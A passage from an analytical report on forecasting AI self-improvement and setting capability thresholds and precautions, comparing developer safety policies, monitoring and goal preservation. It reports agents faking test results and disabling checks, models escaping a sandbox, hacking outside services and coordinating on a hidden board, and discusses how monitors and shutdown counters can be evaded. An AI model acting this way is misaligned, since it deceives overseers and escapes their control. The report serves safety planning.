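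The date can depend as much on the type of task as on the trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. If that ratio still holds, AI reached a horizon of one working month on such tasks some time ago. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, horizons seem to be a third to a half as long as on METR's suite, which would delay each milestone by four to six months at a four-month doubling time.

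None of these is a date for AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point in 2025, when people were citing METR's first trend line as proof that AI would replace most remote workers within five years. A month-long horizon applies to software tasks with clear instructions, while an employee's month also includes unclear instructions, coordination with other people, and work that nobody can grade.

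### Dates for each method of self-improvement

Scaffold rewriting has already happened, so a company that used the expert panel's 2050 date to plan for it would be too late. STOP used GPT-4 to improve its own scaffold, and AlphaEvolve was shortening Gemini's training by 2025. Forecasts of general ability are not relevant to whether these methods can start, and how much the methods will add remains uncertain.

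A date for general human-level AI is a poor estimate of when AI will be able to do the research that produces its successor. It will usually be too late, because general human-level AI also requires abilities that the research doesn't need, such as 90th-percentile legal work. It could also be too early if the milestone is minimal AGI, which only has to match typical people at tasks most people can do, and most people can't do AI research. A date for general ability also doesn't mark the beginning of serious danger. A commenter on the summary of AI Impacts' 2023 survey argues that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed HLMI or full automation of labour.

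The available forecasts look quite different when arranged by what the AI has to do:

| What AI must do | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a scaffold in a simple loop | Already possible | STOP |
| Find faster kernels for training | Already in use | AlphaEvolve |
| Replace a company's software engineers | 60% by January 2030 (August estimate) | Halstead |
| Replace a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
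| Do 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 | METR |
| Match typical people at common cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 | Legg |
| Beat very good professionals at all office work | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065, if it happens this century | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | AI Impacts |

Some of the differences between rows arise because the forecasters had seen different evidence. METR's estimate of 2032 is from February 2026, while the last row uses answers from December 2024. Halstead's estimate for replacing engineers also predates METR's Anthropic report, which is why it looks later than the group's newer forecast for the harder job of replacing researchers.

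A planner can state the uncertainty by fixing the method of self-improvement, then varying the threshold and the forecasting method separately. Suppose the plan is about AI that does research for a successor, and the planner isn't sure whether this requires AI to complete month-long or year-long tasks. The extrapolation from 40 hours puts the month-long threshold between April and November 2027, depending on the doubling time, and the year-long threshold between May 2028 and January 2030. Changing the threshold therefore shifts the date by one to two years, while changing the doubling time shifts it by seven to 20 months. Reporting only "2027 to 2030" doesn't show that better evidence about the required task length would narrow the range more than better evidence about the trend.

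The planner should then compare these dates with a forecast that doesn't depend on time horizons, such as METR's forecast of 2032 or one from the revenue method, because definitions account for only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

The planner also needs to state the conditions behind the range. The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a pause or a new law slowed it, the forecast dates would be too early, but this wouldn't show that the model was wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend making such conditions explicit, for example by asking how a date would change under different policies or levels of investment. For the research case, the planner might write: "If nobody deliberately slows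 development, AI could replace a leading company's researchers as early as 2027, but credible estimates extend to about 2032. Scaffold rewriting is possible now." thezvi's advice for 2027, which also applies to such a range, is that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that or has no fallback if things take longer.

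## Setting the threshold that triggers precautions

A forecast of 2027 to 2032 can guide a budget, but it is too wide for a company to use in deciding when to tighten its security. AI developers therefore tie precautions to capabilities instead of dates. An if-then rule specifies a capability and the protections a developer must have in place once a model reaches it. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy based on it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies.

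The trigger has to come before the capability becomes dangerous, because precautions take time. Suppose a company needs nine months to protect its weights from theft. If it starts on the day the weights become dangerous, they stay exposed for nine months, unless the company stops development while it catches up.

A trigger set at "human-level AI" would probably come much too late. A company that waited for general parity as the expert panel defined it, which has a median forecast date of 2050, could act about two decades after AI became able to replace its researchers. The first sign of self-improvement would also be a poor trigger, because STOP and AlphaEvolve would both have set it off without making AI progress hard to control. A more useful trigger is the point between these at which AI changes the pace of research or could continue it without people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind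 have all set their self-improvement thresholds there, and none of these thresholds requires general human-level ability.

### The wording of the thresholds

The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026).

| Company | Threshold | What meets it |
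|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost; *or* it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | High | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
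| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent; *or* a model that causes a generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months |
| Google DeepMind | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | ML R&D automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

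Small differences in wording can change which systems trigger precautions. If AI could replace a research staff at four times the cost, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's automation level. Anthropic's version is safer, since faster research can be worth the extra cost. But Anthropic also requires *full* substitution, so Larch, the imaginary system that could replace a company's researchers with a 20% slowdown, might not qualify.

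OpenAI gives an unusually clear reason for having a High level below Critical: it expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, so it wants to have made significant progress on them at High. A model that reaches High requires stronger security controls, and one that reaches Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 document leaves those safeguards unspecified, so the rule defines when to halt development but not which safeguards would allow it to resume.

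Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each of its thresholds. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly earlier, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. Its new "tracked capability levels" mark lesser dangers that call for lesser precautions. One covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the extra level but calls its definition vague, with no indication of which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached it.

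Google DeepMind requires a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. That could be too late for self-improvement, because a model can speed up research as soon as employees start using it. In 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that large-scale internal use of models at the advanced research levels would also require a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

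### How the thresholds have changed

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI research. From March 2025 it had two levels. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced both with a single threshold, the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

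That wording could mean that AI doubles the rate of progress or that it doubles researchers' productivity, which would probably speed up progress by less. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the rate of progress. Version 3.1 compared the actual rate with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research.

July's version 3.4 also compares the rate of progress with the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Suppose progress used to run at 14 index points a year and rising difficulty would have cut it to 7, but AI keeps it at 14. AI has doubled the rate under April's wording but not under July's, because the rate is no higher than it was before. Anthropic argues that the trend in such a case might well continue without accelerating, and says it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic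 recursive self-improvement.

The change makes sense if runaway acceleration is the only concern. But in this example AI supplies half of the company's progress, so it already has plenty of opportunity to affect how the company trains successors. If a new discovery then made research easier, progress could jump before anyone had prepared. Anthropic covers some of this danger with a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage. It also acknowledges that earlier or more measurable research thresholds, with less demanding precautions, might be sensible.

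Google was still using its levels in October, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against them. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* designated the company's first Critical model, for its ability in cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. By the end of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. Because such a rule applies to every leading-edge run, it depends less on anyone noticing that a model has crossed a threshold.

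### Doubled progress and fivefold progress

Anthropic illustrates its doubling test with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, giving ninefold "effective" growth. Doubling that rate means achieving two years' growth in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth.

The same illustration shows how much progress accumulates while a company waits to be sure. At the usual rate of ninefold effective growth a year, six months bring threefold growth. At double speed, six months bring a full year of progress, or ninefold growth. At five times the usual speed, they bring two and a half years of progress, or 243-fold growth (9^2.5).

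| Pace | Progress in six months | Effective growth | Growth needed from software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 6 months' worth | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Double | 1 year's worth | 9-fold | 5.2-fold |
| Five times | 2.5 years' worth | 243-fold | 140-fold |

The last column is for the case where AI speeds up software progress but computing power keeps growing at its usual threefold a year. Software then has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and nine times as fast to raise it fivefold. If progress grows as the square root of research labour, as in earlier examples, this takes 9 and 81 times the labour, respectively. Both thresholds, especially OpenAI's, are therefore more demanding than they sound.

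OpenAI calls its fivefold test a lagging indicator, a sign that appears only after a change has taken effect. Its example is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 happening in four weeks. At that pace, six months would bring six new generations before the test was met. The 243-fold figure also leaves out progress made before the pace reaches five times normal. If the pace rose steadily from normal to five times normal over the previous six months, that period would add a year and a half of progress, for a total of four years' progress and 6,561-fold growth.

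Between early September and early November 2026, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by five points, more than twice the usual pace, but only because two companies happened to release strong models about two months apart. A rule that reacted to every such jump would cause constant false alarms. Requiring the faster pace to last before precautions start avoids them, but if the acceleration is real, the company has less time to respond when it needs more.

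Anthropic partly avoids the delay because its threshold also applies if the company *expects* a doubling. It could act on internal results before public models show any acceleration. But expectations are easier to dispute than observations, and a company with a commercial reason to continue may be slow to conclude that a doubling is coming.

Google DeepMind's acceleration level is also lagging, since it applies once progress has already accelerated "substantially". The level gives no figure for "substantially", so two managers at the company could agree that progress was 40% faster than before and still disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

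### The case against OpenAI's threshold

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues mainly that the Critical threshold comes too late, that OpenAI alone certifies it, and that nobody can measure it.

The post estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the fivefold test applied, even if the pace jumped straight to five times normal and stayed there. Six months at that pace gives two and a half years, so the estimate is slightly high, but a gradual rise would easily add the missing half-year. The post dismisses the superhuman-researcher test as too late to be useful. That seems right, because AI that only equalled good researchers could transform the pace of research if a company ran thousands of copies. The High threshold comes earlier, but reaching it triggers only a requirement for better security, so it doesn't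 answer the objection that development would continue.

The second criticism is that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging but none for self-improvement. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later partly filled this gap, but METR had no power over the threshold. OpenAI can also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protections, provided it publicly acknowledges the change, stays more protective than the competitor and finds, by its own assessment, no meaningful increase in overall risk.

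The complaint about measurement is probably the strongest. The framework doesn't define a generation of improvement, a way to compare releases, or the length of "several months", and it doesn't explain how evaluators should recognise a superhuman research scientist. The post adds that Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for one of the best-measured trends, the efficiency of the main stage of training, runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. A fivefold acceleration should be visible despite that noise if it lasted long enough. But an increase from threefold to fivefold might not be, and that increase decides whether OpenAI has to stop.

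### Testing the proposed replacement

The post suggests that OpenAI halt development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body deciding when that has happened. It chooses two months on the grounds that a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. One advantage of this proposal is that an outside organisation would produce the number. Another is that the rule would respond to what a model can do, without waiting for months of faster progress.

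The two-month threshold still needs a more precise definition. METR counts working time, so two months is about 333 hours, while counting every hour on the calendar would give about 1,460. The post estimated roughly two years to prepare at a doubling time of 3.5 months. That fits the larger number, because going from 12 hours to 1,460 takes 6.9 doublings, or 24 months. Reaching 333 hours takes only 4.8 doublings, or 17 months.

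Starting from the more recent horizon of about 40 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach 333 hours in 11 months, around August 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027. The proposed red line could therefore arrive at about the same time as the AI it is supposed to precede. (The post concedes that two months may be too permissive.)

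The measurement is also imprecise. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated cheating, and a company facing a shutdown at 333 hours would have a strong interest in that choice. The rule would have to specify in advance how to treat cheating, which task suite to use, how much confidence to require, and what happens when METR replaces the suite.

Because most of METR's tasks have checkable results, a model could also pass a time horizon of 333 hours and still be a mediocre researcher, or be an excellent research assistant at a much shorter horizon. The horizon is better used as one of several triggers, set below 333 hours and tied to a precaution less drastic than a halt. The company could then use results on research tests like *TasteVal*, along with its own data on its pace, to help decide whether to stop.

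### From safety levels to safety arguments

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections matched to levels of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment and the predefined levels for future models. For the Automated R&D threshold, it recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic promises some measures regardless of what competitors do, but meeting that standard isn't one of them.

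Anthropic gives two main reasons. First, it found lists of controls for future models too rigid, because nobody yet knows which evaluations or protections will be suitable. Second, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the leading edge.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a further reason that applies to all if-then rules. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold triggers a very expensive precaution, the company has an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic's experience with the AI R&D-4 threshold shows how much room for judgement there can be. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments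 than the company would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Williams and Freund mainly worry that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore convincing signal of danger, whereas a report in which Anthropic acknowledged high risk but justified deployment would cause much less alarm. They also point out that under AI R&D-4, Anthropic had committed to an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic has dropped both that commitment and the earlier trigger, and other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

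They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favorably as they studied it. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors didn't match them, so the pause was never unconditional. They preferred honest limits to a promise the company would not keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, also notes that the company could always revise its commitments, but concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

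Honesty about limits is a fair reason to drop the pause but a weaker reason to drop the earlier trigger. Anthropic could have kept the entry-level-researcher threshold and attached a less demanding precaution to it, such as a mandatory outside review. The current policy requires such a review only if a model crosses the Automated R&D threshold and Anthropic has also significantly redacted its risk report, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for one.

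Arguments are also harder to check than lists. An outsider can find out whether a company has installed a particular control but, as Anthropic acknowledges, may disagree with the company about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model past the Automated R&D threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make the strong argument. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak protections, where Anthropic thinks stopping alone would do the least good.

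### Legal rules and proposed standards

Williams and Freund write that company policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the AI Act's code of practice calls for developers to produce safety and security reports. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 lets developers define their own capability thresholds, so it gives planners no official threshold for self-improvement. But its quarterly reports are due whether or not a company admits to crossing a threshold.

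Anthropic and OpenAI address their legal obligations in separate compliance documents. A statute could therefore require action on a model that meets neither company's self-improvement threshold, or require none on a model that does meet one.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed international technical standards that would address self-improvement directly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the standards would include shared measures of progress towards RSI and rules for human oversight that trigger an immediate review. National governments would choose whether to adopt them, and OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI unless they can do so safely.

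OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks company policies may eventually need to become widely mandated standards, possibly involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies (Kumari, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Outside oversight would answer the complaint about self-certification, but auditors would still need a measurable threshold.

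### Choosing a safety margin

A planner who has decided which capability would be dangerous still has to decide how far below it to put the trigger. That depends on how wrong the measurement could be, how quickly capability is growing, and how long the precautions take. For a time horizon, these fit into one formula:

trigger = dangerous horizon / (error factor × 2^((preparation time + gap between tests) / doubling time))

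Suppose AI becomes able to do the research for a successor at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Preparing takes six months, and the company tests its models every three months, so up to nine months could pass between reaching the trigger and being ready. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows 5.7-fold in that time. The true horizon might also be 2.3 times the measured one, given a timing error of the size discussed earlier. The trigger should then be a measured horizon of 167 / (2.3 × 5.7), or about 13 hours.

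| Preparation time | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 hours | 23 hours | 9 hours |
| 6 months | 30 hours | 13 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 4 hours | 24 minutes |

Recent models are at about 40 hours, so under the assumptions in the middle of the table, the time to start preparing has already passed. The right-hand column matters because self-improvement could shorten the doubling time during the preparation. A planner who uses only the past trend ignores the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

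Anthropic used to require a fixed sixfold buffer in scale between a model it had tested and the capability it was worried about. If the buffer is measured in effective scale, and effective scale grows ninefold a year, it lasts almost ten months at the usual pace, about five months at double that pace, and about two months at five times that pace. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. Google DeepMind doesn't specify the size of its margin, but it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the current thresholds.

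When measurements are poor, a developer can also take precautions until it can rule out that a threshold has been met, instead of waiting for proof that it has. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It added monitoring right away, before deciding in September that the model had definitely met the threshold. The same approach would suit self-improvement. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3. That evidence would not trigger precautions under a rule that requires proof of a doubling, but it would under a rule that requires precautions until the company can rule out a doubling. The drawback is more false alarms, which become more frequent as tests saturate.

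Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that the abilities it had specified didn't justify its ASL-3 protections, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that calls for more evaluation and faster preparation. A checkpoint of this kind is a good model for early triggers, which may turn out to be false alarms. If the dangerous horizon in the example is a working year instead of a month, a company that followed the 13-hour trigger will have started its precautions about 13 months too soon. That would be tolerable if it had spent the time on planning and extra tests, but very expensive if it had stopped training.

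Preparation time is the hardest of these inputs to estimate, as OpenAI's experience this summer shows. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and it had not yet moved many Astra workloads to the new security standard. Other protections take far longer. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, argues that the highest level of security in RAND's scheme for protecting weights isn't currently possible. A company that waited for a model to set off the trigger before starting work on that level would be too late, wherever the threshold was set.

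## Matching precautions to the method of self-improvement

How long a company needs to prepare also depends on the risk it is preparing for. Better security for the weights helps prevent theft, but keeping a scaffold from gaming its own tests requires better tests. Because the methods of self-improvement go wrong in different ways, a single list of precautions for "self-improving AI" would be excessive for some methods and useless for others.

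### How each method goes wrong

A system that rewrites its scaffold keeps changes that raise its score, whether they make the agent better at programming or exploit a weakness in the test. In 2025, some versions of the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine produced false records of having run and passed their software tests. When the developers asked the system to fix this problem, one version scored well by disabling part of the check. The developers could trace what had happened because they had kept a history of every change. The model need not have intended to deceive anyone, since the search keeps versions that score well even if they do so by cheating.

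Searching for faster kernels or better circuits carries a milder form of the same risk. A kernel might give correct answers on every test input but wrong ones on some untested inputs. The error would then affect every model trained with that kernel.

When a system trains on its own output, small errors can accumulate. If each new model repeats all its predecessor's mistakes and gets 5% of the remaining material wrong, about 40% of the material is wrong after ten rounds (1 − 0.95^10). If an independent check corrects 80% of the mistakes in each round, the share that is wrong settles at just over 1%. The check must be independent because an AI judge can come to accept wrong answers, as in the self-play study mentioned earlier.

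If an AI helps to train a successor, its flaws can pass to the next model. Anthropic is concerned that models used extensively inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Flaws could also pass on by accident, for instance if a model that grades training examples scores flattering answers slightly higher than accurate ones. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* says that each generation shapes the next more as AI does a greater share of the work. A flaw in a model's weights may be harder to remove than a bad line in a scaffold, which a programmer can find and delete, because it may be spread over billions of numbers. Replacing the model might not help if the replacement learned from the same data.

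When many agents do research, people may not have time to review their work. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If a person needs one hour to review ten hours of agent work, review would take about two and a half hours of each researcher's day at that ratio, and the whole day at ten agent-workdays per human workday. For now, people see much of the work because agents need help with it. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. As agents need less help, researchers will see less of the agents' work unless someone deliberately checks it.

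In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know existed. OpenAI said it had been closely monitoring only its highest-risk work.

### Keeping goals through self-modification

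An AI that starts with good goals also has to keep them as it changes. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want to kill people. Most goals similarly give an agent a reason to preserve them, but this helps only if the agent can predict what a change will do.

An AI that modifies itself would have to predict the effects of its changes very well. If it makes a million changes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, the chance that none of them does is only 37%. Some early researchers therefore wanted mathematical proof that each change was safe.

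Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling agents" in a 2013 paper. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent tiles if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

1. A parent agent reasons with a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, called T. It acts only if it can prove in T that the action is safe.
2. The parent wants to build a more capable child that follows the same rule and also uses T.
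3. The parent can't check all the child's future actions individually, because the child will think of actions that the parent can't foresee. It needs a general argument.
4. The natural argument is that the child will act only if T proves the action safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that the child's actions will therefore be safe.
5. The parent has to prove all of this in T, including the claim that whatever T proves is true. If T is consistent, it can't.

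The last step follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. Suppose an action is dangerous, and let P be "this action is safe". If T could prove that whatever it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that the dangerous action is safe.

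The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P." The proof assumes that T can prove "if T proves P, then P".

1. Suppose T proves L. T can also verify that it has proved L, and L then gives it P. So if T proves L, T proves P.
2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1. Combining it with the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
3. That sentence is L, so T has proved L.
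4. By step 1, T therefore proves P.

A parent can still trust a child that uses a weaker set of axioms, because the parent's system, T, can prove that some weaker systems are reliable. But the grandchild's axioms would have to be weaker still, so each generation could prove less than the one before. This is a serious defect in a process meant to produce ever more capable agents. A Gödel machine has the same problem if its new code will also rely on proofs in the same system.

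One response is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

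Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market whose prices adjust until no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A reasoner that uses this method learns to trust its future self. If it supposes that it will later consider a statement very likely, it considers the statement likely now. This approximates the trust that Löb's theorem rules out. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, the method needs an impractical amount of computing, and trusting one's future beliefs is different from keeping one's goals.

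One objection is that trained networks don't work by proof. A language model doesn't derive its actions from a set of axioms, and developers judge its successor by testing it. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a forum post about tiling research, accepts that the obstacle matters for RSI that continues to superintelligence. But the commenter would prefer research on systems that can become very capable while their basic learning algorithm stays fixed, because it may be easier to show that these will behave well.

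That objection is convincing for current methods, in which people still control the learning procedure or at least decide whether to adopt a new one. Löb's theorem doesn't limit what those methods can do. But the third step of the tiling argument still applies, because no developer can check everything a more capable successor might do. Even preserving goals perfectly wouldn't be enough, because the process would also preserve any small mistakes in the first model's goals.

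### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky had suggested a much simpler safeguard, "controlled ascent", in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He thought any self-improving system, however primitive, should slow down and wait for its programmers if it began changing unusually fast. He was worried about a "hard takeoff", self-improvement so fast that people have no time to respond. When Douglas Lenat first ran Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible.

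The simplest version counts improvements. Yudkowsky imagines a system that makes about 1,000 improvements, such as a new rule of thumb or a better setting, on an ordinary day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the program alerts the programmers, saves its state and shuts down. The program checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a great deal in an hour.

A better version counts only improvements that nobody has validated. Programmers validate them by confirming that the system still looked all right at some recent point, such as half an hour ago. They can let it run at full speed for as long as they are watching. If they leave, the count builds up. The response also becomes more gradual:

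| Unvalidated improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Send an early alert |
| 50,000 | Stop self-improvement but keep running |
| 51,000 | Save and shut down |
| 51,050 | Trigger a separate emergency shutdown if the AI has not stopped |

At the ordinary pace, a two-week holiday would produce 14,000 unvalidated improvements, enough to trigger an alert but not a stop. Yudkowsky expected nearly all alarms to be false, with no takeoff under way. He still thought they would be useful, because programmers should be present for any steep rise in ability instead of discovering it the next morning.

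Yudkowsky called the programmed counter "only a makeshift safeguard". It would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements, or one that happened within the first 50,000 improvements. An AI might also remove the counter because it looked like a bug. An AI that understood its own code would notice any attempt to switch off its self-improvement, so the safeguard would eventually depend on the AI's cooperation. The AI would need to accept that it could be wrong about itself, and that changing too much without outside guidance could spoil its goals.

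Counting changes is the weakest part of the proposal today. AIDE² accepted only seven changes in eight days, and a single new training method could matter more than 50,000 small adjustments. The limit on unreviewed change holds up much better. A company could restrict how much code its agents may merge, or how many training runs they may start, before a person has reviewed their earlier work. This would slow the agents down exactly when review was falling behind, without anyone having to decide whether the agents had reached human level.

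### Precautions before and during training

Developers should protect the evaluator first. An agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests that grade it or the records of its results, and its final grade should come from material it hasn't seen. Developers can also set traps. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, provided that it didn't recognise that it was being tested.

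A complete log helps with every method, because investigators can't trace a flaw back through several models if nobody recorded how they were made. Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the principles it has published for its models.

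OpenAI's monitoring already works in stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within the next 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

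An hour is a quick response for a company, but AI agents act faster than that, so automatic blocking is safer than waiting for a person when the problem is an attack on other computers. Yudkowsky had rejected hourly checks in 2001. An hour's delay matters much less if the problem is a gradual flaw in training data. The investigators also rely partly on the reasoning that models write down before they act, which research from Anthropic and others shows doesn't always reflect a model's motives accurately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this written reasoning.

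A model can influence research as soon as employees start using it, so developers need to test its alignment before then as well as before a public release. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI has begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Anthropic plans systematic assessments that examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour, and that include attempts to defeat Anthropic's own auditing methods. Anthropic also warns in its policy that once AI does much of the analysis behind a safety assessment, people should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

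A thief who stole the weights could start the same self-improvement loop without any of these precautions. Anthropic says adequate protection at its Automated R&D threshold would probably mean roughly Security Level 4, the second-highest of RAND's five. The policy recommends that developers also guard against their own staff, including the chief executive. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations using AI in high-stakes settings should treat the models themselves as possible insider threats, since a model can misuse access that someone deliberately gave it. In practice, this means giving a research agent only the permissions its current task needs.

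A person should approve each successor before it replaces the current model. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that nobody has clear criteria for what makes human approval meaningful. If agents spend thousands of hours building a model and a manager has one day to approve it, the manager may only be approving the agents' summary. The paper recommends that developers keep a thorough understanding of the safety-critical details of training and testing, even as AI takes over the work. It also calls for tools that detect internal agents misusing computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. At a minimum, an approver needs evidence that didn't all come from the systems under review, enough time to examine it, and the authority to reject the model.

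### OpenAI's pause in July and August 2026

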